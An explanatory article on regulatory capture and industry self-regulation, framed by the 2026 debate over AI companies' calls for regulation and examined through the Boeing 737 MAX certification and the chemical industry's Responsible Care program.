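# Regulatory capture and self-regulation in the AI industry, the Boeing comparison, and whether companies' calls for regulation are sincere

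## What capture, self-regulation and liability mean

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or another special interest, instead of the public. In late 2026 the term became central to an American argument about artificial intelligence. On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, published appeals for limits on their own industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford such rules and startups could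 not, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*. Congress had passed no statute written for these models. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that it had already stalled on the subject in June. Some states had passed their own laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those covering the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois.

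### Regulatory capture

The theory behind Sacks's charge dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce, which no company can, and Stigler listed four ways an industry may want to use that power. It can seek a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or government help in fixing prices. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms who then share it. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

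Voters seldom refuse, though in principle they could. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains this with an idea that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson. An import quota might be worth millions to each of a few producers, so they organize, lobby and pay for campaigns. It might cost each consumer a few dollars a year, too little to make it worth finding out about.

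Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound payload if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, so the data are consistent both with railroads influencing the limits and with states protecting their roads, which is an ordinary public reason to limit weight.

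Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated it with him ever since. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Some of Stigler's own figures also fit poorly with the popular view that the largest companies write the rules. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

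In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, rules that improve health or safety overall can still hurt competition (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, which an established firm can afford more easily than a small one. Many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer. A burden on small competitors therefore does not by itself show whom a rule was meant to serve.

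In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that observers see capture behind almost any regulatory failure. They wanted a definition that evidence could test. Theirs, quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single bad decision does not meet this definition, nor does a rule that enriches an industry that did nothing to bring it about. The review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* notes that this makes capture hard to establish. An industry can still have partial influence without meeting the definition, and Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

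One form of influence, material capture, works through rewards, such as campaign money for a legislator or the prospect of a better-paid job for an official. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in MPR News' *Not just airplanes* that an official may well expect to work for the regulated industry in a few years.

In informational capture, an agency depends on a company for data and expertise and so comes to see the product as the company presents it, even if the company offers no reward. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, partly because agencies don't know enough to regulate new technology and turn to the industry for guidance.

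Cultural capture occurs when officials adopt the regulated industry's view of what is reasonable because they share the training, social circle and assumptions of the people they regulate. They may do so in good faith. James Kwak's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume applies the idea to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but the idea is much older. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the young Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a body got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

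### Telling capture from agreement

Scholars have often quoted Olney's letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter is only a prediction by a man who may have had an interest in the matter, not direct evidence of how the commission behaved. They object to more recent work on the same grounds. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it, and inferred that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but a rule can also survive because of inertia, because any change is hard to get past Congress and the president, or because the public likes it.

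Judging whether a regulator is captured requires a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Suppose an agency drops a safety test that manufacturers dislike. If the test never caught a fault, outside engineers also think it useless, and the agency rules against the manufacturers in other cases, it probably agreed with them for good reasons. The case for capture is stronger if the decision conflicts with the statute's purpose, similar decisions keep coming, and internal records show managers overruling their own engineers after a call from the company. The hardest thing to establish is what the agency would have decided if the company had said nothing. This is even harder with informational and cultural capture, because a sincere official leaves no record of favors.

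Carpenter's test fits federal AI policy poorly, because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for an agency to stray from. Sacks's complaint is closer to Stigler's original theory, because it concerns a law that an industry might obtain, before any agency applies it.

### Who writes, checks and enforces a rule

In self-regulation, companies or their associations set, check and enforce their own rules. A government can instead do all of this, but companies often do part of it, and how much they do varies widely.

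| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who enforces | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Companies or their association | The same | The same | Age ratings for films in the United States |
| Government-backed self-regulation | Companies, within terms set by an agency | Mostly the companies | The agency, which can withdraw its approval | An employer with its own safety program, exempt from routine inspections |
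| Delegated certification | Government | The company's own employees, on the agency's behalf | Government | A railroad certifying its own train engineers |
| Third-party audit | Government or a standards body | An organization the company does not control | Government, or customers who insist on the audit | A private garage inspecting a car for the state |
| Direct government inspection | Government | Government inspectors | Government | A county health inspector in a restaurant kitchen |

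On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which, according to VandeHei and Allen, they agreed to "self-police." That accord belongs in the first row. Sacks had defended that division of labor earlier in the month, as the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* indicates. The employer in the second row takes part in the Voluntary Protection Program run by the federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* explains that the program spares employers routine inspections in exchange for safety measures of their own.

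In delegated certification, as in self-regulation, the company's staff do the checking, but they apply a legal requirement and their finding is official. For example, a railroad certifies its own engineers under a federal requirement. In a third-party audit, an outsider makes the finding, although the company often still chooses and pays the auditor.

Many systems combine these arrangements. Drug manufacturers test their own drugs, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then review the data. Governments also move an industry from one arrangement to another. Owners of offshore oil rigs could certify their own equipment each year. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, according to MPR News, the Obama administration made well operators hire independent third parties for safety checks, and the first Trump administration then tried to loosen that requirement. The Department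 of Agriculture gave the meat industry a larger role in inspection when it let slaughterhouse employees do part of the work of inspecting hogs.

### Why governments delegate

Companies know their products better than any agency does, and an agency would have to spend heavily to catch up. In 2019 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that ending its reliance on aircraft makers for certification tests would take nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees. Hiring would also be hard, because manufacturers pay engineers more than the government does and so attract many of the people who could check their work. Delegation also saves time, because a company's engineers can examine a design as it changes, while approvals at a short-staffed agency are delayed.

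Peter Van Doren of the libertarian Cato Institute told MPR News that delegation arrangements had drawn little notice because, with a few exceptions, they worked. But the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, had criticized the FAA's version as far back as the 1990s.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after Boeing's employees had done much of the work of certifying the model. Drawing on that case, Brookings says delegation is more likely to go wrong when the company has a reason to withhold information, when the agency has too few people or too little expertise to follow the work, and when the company has political influence over the agency or can offer its officials jobs. These conditions can reinforce one another. Officials who stop doing the tests gradually lose the skill to judge them and then rely still more on the company's account, which is how delegation can lead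 to informational capture.

A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a selfish reason to be careful, even if nobody inspects it. Some analysts thought this incentive would keep aircraft makers careful about safety, since crashes tend to follow soon after the error and investigators usually find the cause. The 737 MAX suggests that the incentive can fail even under those favorable conditions. It is weaker where harm takes decades to appear or is hard to trace, as with much pollution.

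### Liability

Rules and inspections are meant to prevent harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies afterward, usually through a lawsuit. Most injury claims in the United States are brought under state tort law, much of which judges have developed case by case.

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and manufacturers owe one to the people who use their products. *Negligence* is breaching that duty and causing harm by doing so. An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused the injury. A driver who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit may not have to compensate someone who ran out from behind a parked van.

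Under *strict liability*, a company can owe damages however careful it was. A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for damage to the house next door, and a bottler can be liable for a bottle that left the factory cracked even if its quality control was excellent. The injured person still has to prove that the blast or the crack caused the harm. Proof that a company behaved responsibly can defeat a negligence claim, but it helps much less against a strict liability claim.

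*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts can also find it where a state law conflicts with a federal one. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one such plan by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Depending on its wording, a preemption clause may displace only rules made by state legislatures and agencies, or it may also take away people's right to sue under state law.

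That second possibility bears on a common argument for leaving AI to the courts. Dickinson argues that general principles of tort, contract and criminal law can already deal with harm from new technology, and that special statutes invite capture by large companies. The tort part of this argument assumes that injured people can sue. If Congress preempted their claims, they would have only whatever remedy the federal law provided instead.

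## How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft and what went wrong

Critics who think AI companies should not police themselves often point to the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on board the two planes died. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The FAA had approved the design only in March 2017, and Boeing's own employees had made most of the official findings behind that approval.

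The most detailed public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and they accuse the FAA outright of regulatory capture, so their judgments call for some caution. But they had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, including internal emails that let readers follow MCAS from one check to the next.

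### From individual designees to the ODA

The FAA has let people outside the agency make official findings for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. Under the older American system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers as "designated engineering representatives". Some were consultants and others worked for a manufacturer, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA.

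*Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, by the FAA engineer Mike Dostert, describes how the designee system worked for Boeing's models from the 747 to the 777. Boeing nominated a candidate, and FAA engineers watched the candidate in training to judge technical competence, grasp of the regulations and ethical behavior. They then decided how much authority to grant. An approved designee could take a problem directly to the FAA's engineers. Dostert wants this system back, and his account may be biased in its favor.

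Boeing paid its designees' salaries even then, so the conflict of interest is as old as the practice. The FAA's power over their appointments held it in check. One engineer who had served under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer described, because according to the House committee, the FAA very rarely removes a designee, and in one case from the 1990s it took more than three years to act on its concerns.

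In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was fully in place by 2009. Under the ODA, the FAA authorizes a company instead of appointing individuals, and a unit inside the company makes the findings. Because Boeing had long experience with delegation, its managers could choose and supervise the unit's roughly 1,500 "authorized representatives" with minimal FAA involvement. Other Boeing staff decided which of these designees' questions to pass on to the FAA's specialists. The agency wanted this buffer, partly because designees' inquiries were taking up its engineers' time. Dostert adds that Boeing required designees to get permission before contacting the FAA.

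The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work to manufacturers and save its own engineers for designs that were new or critical to safety. By that logic, it should have reviewed MCAS itself.

Congress and the FAA widened the program over the following decade with the industry's help. A 2012 statute required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. In response, the agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA, and the committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. In February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected, writing that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a large financial stake will always make the right finding.

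The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 expanded delegation further. Dostert explains that the FAA could previously retain any item it wished, but the act requires it to delegate findings to an authorized company unless the agency can prove a need to keep them. He counts lobbying for more delegation among Boeing's failings, and *The New York Times* reported in October 2019 that Boeing had pushed for these provisions. The president signed the act on October 5, 2018, 19 months after the MAX's approval and 24 days before the Lion Air crash, so it cannot explain what happened to MCAS, but it does show what the industry was asking for at the time. The act also required the FAA to create an office to oversee the ODA program and to convene an expert panel to review it.

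### What the 96 percent figure measures

The common claim that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work appears to come from a July 2019 *New York Times* article, which attributed the figure to an FAA official and applied it to 2018, the year after the MAX's approval. The nearest official figure covers four American manufacturers, not just Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general, citing FAA data, reported that they approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

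Neither of these numbers is for the MAX. The inspector general found that the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted certification plans and put the initial share at about 40 percent.

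These figures give every task equal weight, so a finding about a cabin sign can count as much as one about the flight controls. An agency could delegate 96 percent of the work and still oversee safety carefully if it kept the most important tasks. The rise from a third to 87 percent is more informative because it includes work that the FAA had at first decided to do itself.

### How MCAS passed each check

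In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It instead put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s that sits low to the ground. To make them fit, engineers mounted them farther forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher, raising the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one required test maneuver, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although regulations called for a smooth increase in force.

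Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilot.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and so could not check its reading against the other. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software would respond as though the aircraft were about to stall, even in level flight.

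Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. According to Dostert, the Southwest Airlines contract alone carried a $280 million penalty if the aircraft needed such training. In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator that Boeing had installed on its 787, citing cost and the risk that it would trigger a simulator requirement. The company also persuaded the FAA that a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots rank simultaneous warnings, would be impractical and too expensive on the MAX.

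In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will react within four seconds. The test should have cast doubt on that assumption, but Boeing did not share the result with the FAA. Several designees knew of it between 2015 and 2018 and did not report it either, as no rule required them to.

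At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call the system. According to the minutes, if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. A designee, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed. A Boeing lawyer later told the House committee that the employees had decided to keep the name, but didn't mention their decision to describe the system differently to outsiders. The inspector general concluded in a February 2021 report that this presentation contributed to the FAA not giving MCAS special attention. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

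The international review found that the FAA at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. Dostert reports that an FAA manager told the inspector general this was because of limited resources and a tight schedule.

In December 2015, a designee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

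In 2016, after flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Because a stabilizer has less effect in slower air, Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move it in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Engineers also removed a safeguard. The first version had acted only if it also detected a high g-force, which slow flight does not produce. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had submitted to the FAA still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. The same analysis did not allow for MCAS resetting itself and acting again after a pilot had countered it. Two full activations could take the stabilizer close to its physical limit, and on the Lion Air flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

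Boeing's program leaders approved the redesign on March 30, 2016. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the agency agreed. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request. Three FAA offices were involved, and the committee's records show that they shared little information with one another.

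| FAA office | Its job | What it knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decide what training pilots need | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash, though it had let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversee Boeing's ODA | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash, because Boeing neither told it nor updated the certification plans |
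| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Take part in flight tests and approve the results | Staff knew, because the change affected their tests, but they did not tell the other offices |

The last warning came in June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft against repeated MCAS activations. A designee asked whether airline pilots could cope, and what MCAS would do with false sensor data. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA did not hear about the concern. Repeated MCAS activations and false sensor data later brought down both aircraft.

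The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. A draft report found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, and managers were still reviewing it when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

Designees could keep quiet about most of this without breaking a rule, because their legal task was to determine whether a design complied with the regulations. They did not have to tell the FAA about a concern that fell outside a specific requirement, and Boeing's internal procedures made it harder to do so voluntarily.

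### Pressure on the designees

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its ODA unit. More than 520 members responded, about a third of the unit. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about consequences if they reported it. Of those who had perceived pressure, 80 percent had experienced it more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

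Since about two thirds of the unit did not respond, the true share across the unit may be higher or lower than 39 percent. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and people who feared retaliation less likely. But even if nobody else had felt any pressure, the 200 or so who reported it would make up about one in seven of Boeing's designees. Undue pressure here also covers more than threats from a boss. In their comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, responded to the survey by telling Congress that 97 percent of employees understood how to report undue pressure. That did not address the 29 percent who were afraid to report it.

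Boeing was not alone in this. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) cites Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer, who said GE had made him responsible both for preparing engines for conformity tests and for running those tests on the FAA's behalf.

FAA staff felt some of the same pressure. A survey of the agency's aviation safety organization, which ended in February 2020, drew replies from 1,814 of 7,147 people. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54 percent thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The crashes and the publicity around them may have influenced these answers. Some results were more positive, with 69 percent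 of respondents across the organization saying they were comfortable reporting safety issues.

The agency had known about conflicts of interest in Boeing's ODA for years. In a December 2015 settlement that closed 13 cases and investigations over quality and compliance, Boeing had to agree that the unit's two most senior officials "will not advocate" for the company. It paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay another $6.6 million, most of it for failing to meet its obligations under that settlement. The rest resolved two other cases, one of which included an allegation of undue pressure on ODA members. For comparison, Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

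### Capture, thin staffing, error or the pilots

The House committee's best evidence of capture is a series of decisions in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing. An FAA engineer warned that the 787's lithium battery could cause an uncontrolled fire without a fireproof enclosure. The FAA approved the aircraft without one and had to ground it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that the repair then included a steel box vented to the outside, as the engineer had first proposed. Managers also accepted a rudder cable design for the MAX that, by Dostert's account, concerned roughly a dozen of the agency's safety engineers and managers. He also alleges that when officials were telling the public they had no data to justify grounding the MAX, the agency's Seattle office had already sent headquarters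 an analysis in favor of doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada.

Repeated decisions of this kind, made at Boeing's urging, come close to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. MCAS fits that definition less well. No FAA manager overruled an engineer about the redesign, because the engineers most likely to object did not know about it. The MCAS case is closer to informational capture, or to deception, which prosecutors later alleged.

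A shortage of staff is a less sinister explanation. The international review found that the FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 designees. That left two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new to the work. Dostert argues that managers created a small office for Boeing on purpose, to keep engineers they considered too cautious from slowing certification down. He writes that the Seattle office had certified the 757, 767 and 777 with fewer people than it had by the time of his paper, and that the agency has more than 44,000 employees. He also disputes the estimate of 10,000 extra employees that the FAA's acting head gave Congress. More engineers would have helped little as long as nobody told them about the redesign, and the office that did know about it did not tell neighboring offices.

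Much of the record is consistent with good-faith mistakes. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react matched the FAA's guidance. The engineers who dismissed a designee's worries were applying the regulations as they read them. But the June 2013 decision to describe MCAS differently inside and outside Boeing can't be explained as a mistake, because the minutes record the reason for it.

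Others have blamed the pilots and airlines, and investigators did find failings by both. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft, and the photographs he offered as proof of the work showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew regained control after a third pilot, riding as a passenger on the flight deck, told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not note this in the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 never learned of it.

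That earlier flight shows that pilots could defeat MCAS if someone recognized the fault, and how much Boeing was relying on luck after removing MCAS from the manual. The captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the captain of the Ethiopian flight more than 5,500, though his first officer had only 207. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies but that manufacturers should first build aircraft without "inadvertent traps". Pilot skill and maintenance may explain why one crew survived and two did not, but Boeing had still built an airliner that one bad sensor could put into a dive.

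### The defenders' case

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record. In the two decades before the crashes, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger was killed. After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed a special committee, which in January 2020 judged the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation.

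This record is good evidence that flying can be very safe when company employees make official findings. It is weaker evidence for the ODA in particular, because regulators had approved the designs of most airliners in service in those years under earlier arrangements. The figures also cover only US airlines, so they exclude both MAX crashes. The House committee examined the ODA's role in two new Boeing airliners, the 787 and the 737 MAX. The FAA grounded both, though the committee concedes that the ODA was not to blame for every problem on either. The committee did not study other manufacturers' ODAs, which may have worked better. It also suspects that the safety record did some harm by encouraging Boeing and the FAA to treat compliance with the rules as proof of safety.

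### Reform and prosecution

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The act kept delegation but restored parts of the older system. The FAA must now approve each member of an ODA unit itself and assign its own safety advisors to communicate with them. It may not delegate work on a safety-critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and required companies to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks.

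The FAA was slow to carry this out. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, and by November it had not run the annual safety culture survey that the act required. In February 2021, the inspector general had found that the FAA had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee Boeing's 1,500 designees, hardly more staff than before the crashes. At the end of 2021, according to the Senate committee, the FAA's Boeing office was still investigating undue pressure in the ODA.

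The criminal case went on longer and ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about the redesigned MCAS. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and the department put off prosecution for three years. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

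In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly over how the parties would choose an independent monitor. Under a new administration, the department agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, payments to families and spending on safety and compliance. O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He wrote that he did not believe the dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it.

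Boeing lost far more outside the courtroom. The Senate committee put the cost of the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion. Boeing had been weighing a $280 million penalty for simulator training, and would have done much better to pay it. Defenders of self-certification usually cite such losses as a reason to trust a manufacturer's self-interest, but nobody at Boeing seems to have compared the two sums in 2016.

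### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair, and nobody had recorded the removal or checked that the bolts went back in.

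This was a failure of manufacturing, whereas MCAS was a failure of design, and the FAA treats the two separately. A *type certificate* approves a design, while an *airworthiness certificate*, issued at the end of production, confirms that a particular aircraft is safe to operate. In 2019 the FAA had taken away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so FAA inspectors were responsible for the one on the Alaska aircraft. They did not notice that bolts were missing behind a cabin panel. Government control of the final check was not enough, because the mistake had happened earlier and left no paperwork.

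The following month, the expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 act published its review of Boeing's safety culture, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that what senior managers said about safety didn't match what other employees experienced. Boeing had reorganized the ODA unit so that company managers had fewer chances to interfere with its members. The panel considered this an improvement, but more than seven years after Boeing's own survey, it thought members who reported pressure could still face retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

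The FAA responded to the blowout by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and later relaxed the limit. By the summer of 2026 it had reached 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). The agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. That September the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue them for every new aircraft of both models from July 20. Boeing had lost that power for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality.

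The agency's main reason was that over eight months it had seen comparable quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own. Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two inspectors, since both see aircraft from the same production line. The comparison would show whether Boeing was passing aircraft that the FAA would have stopped, but not whether both were overlooking a defect such as the missing bolts. Boeing's staff also knew throughout that the FAA was watching. The agency gave no defect counts in its announcement. It said that inspectors would use the time they saved to look for problems earlier in production, where the door plug error occurred.

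The decision does not put Boeing in charge of approving new designs. Airways, a trade magazine, reported that Boeing was not recertifying the MAX and 787 designs. This step would not catch a flaw like the one in MCAS, because an aircraft can match its approved design even when that design is dangerous.

Another fault on the MAX had already shown that this step still matters. The design the FAA approved included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this in 2017 and kept delivering aircraft that did not conform to the approved design. One of the FAA's designees at Boeing also knew and did not tell the agency.

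## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power, finance and auditing

Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX under rules that the government had written. In some other industries, companies have also written the rules, and in others they have chosen and paid the outsiders who check their work. Members of a chemical industry program reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, but many people credit an inspection body with making American nuclear plants safer.

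### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

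The association wrote the rules, ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should do but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company checked its own compliance once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke a company's membership, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the program's first decade no company lost its membership for failing to meet the codes.

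Many economists would expect such a program to fail. Heavy polluters could join to improve their image, and members could adopt the codes on paper while skipping the expensive work. Other scholars thought embarrassment in front of peers, new norms and shared know-how could replace penalties. King and Lenox tested these two predictions against each other in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

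King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories must report their toxic chemical emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit in that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

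Companies were more likely to belong to the program if they were large, well known, or polluted more than others in their line of business. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before the program began.

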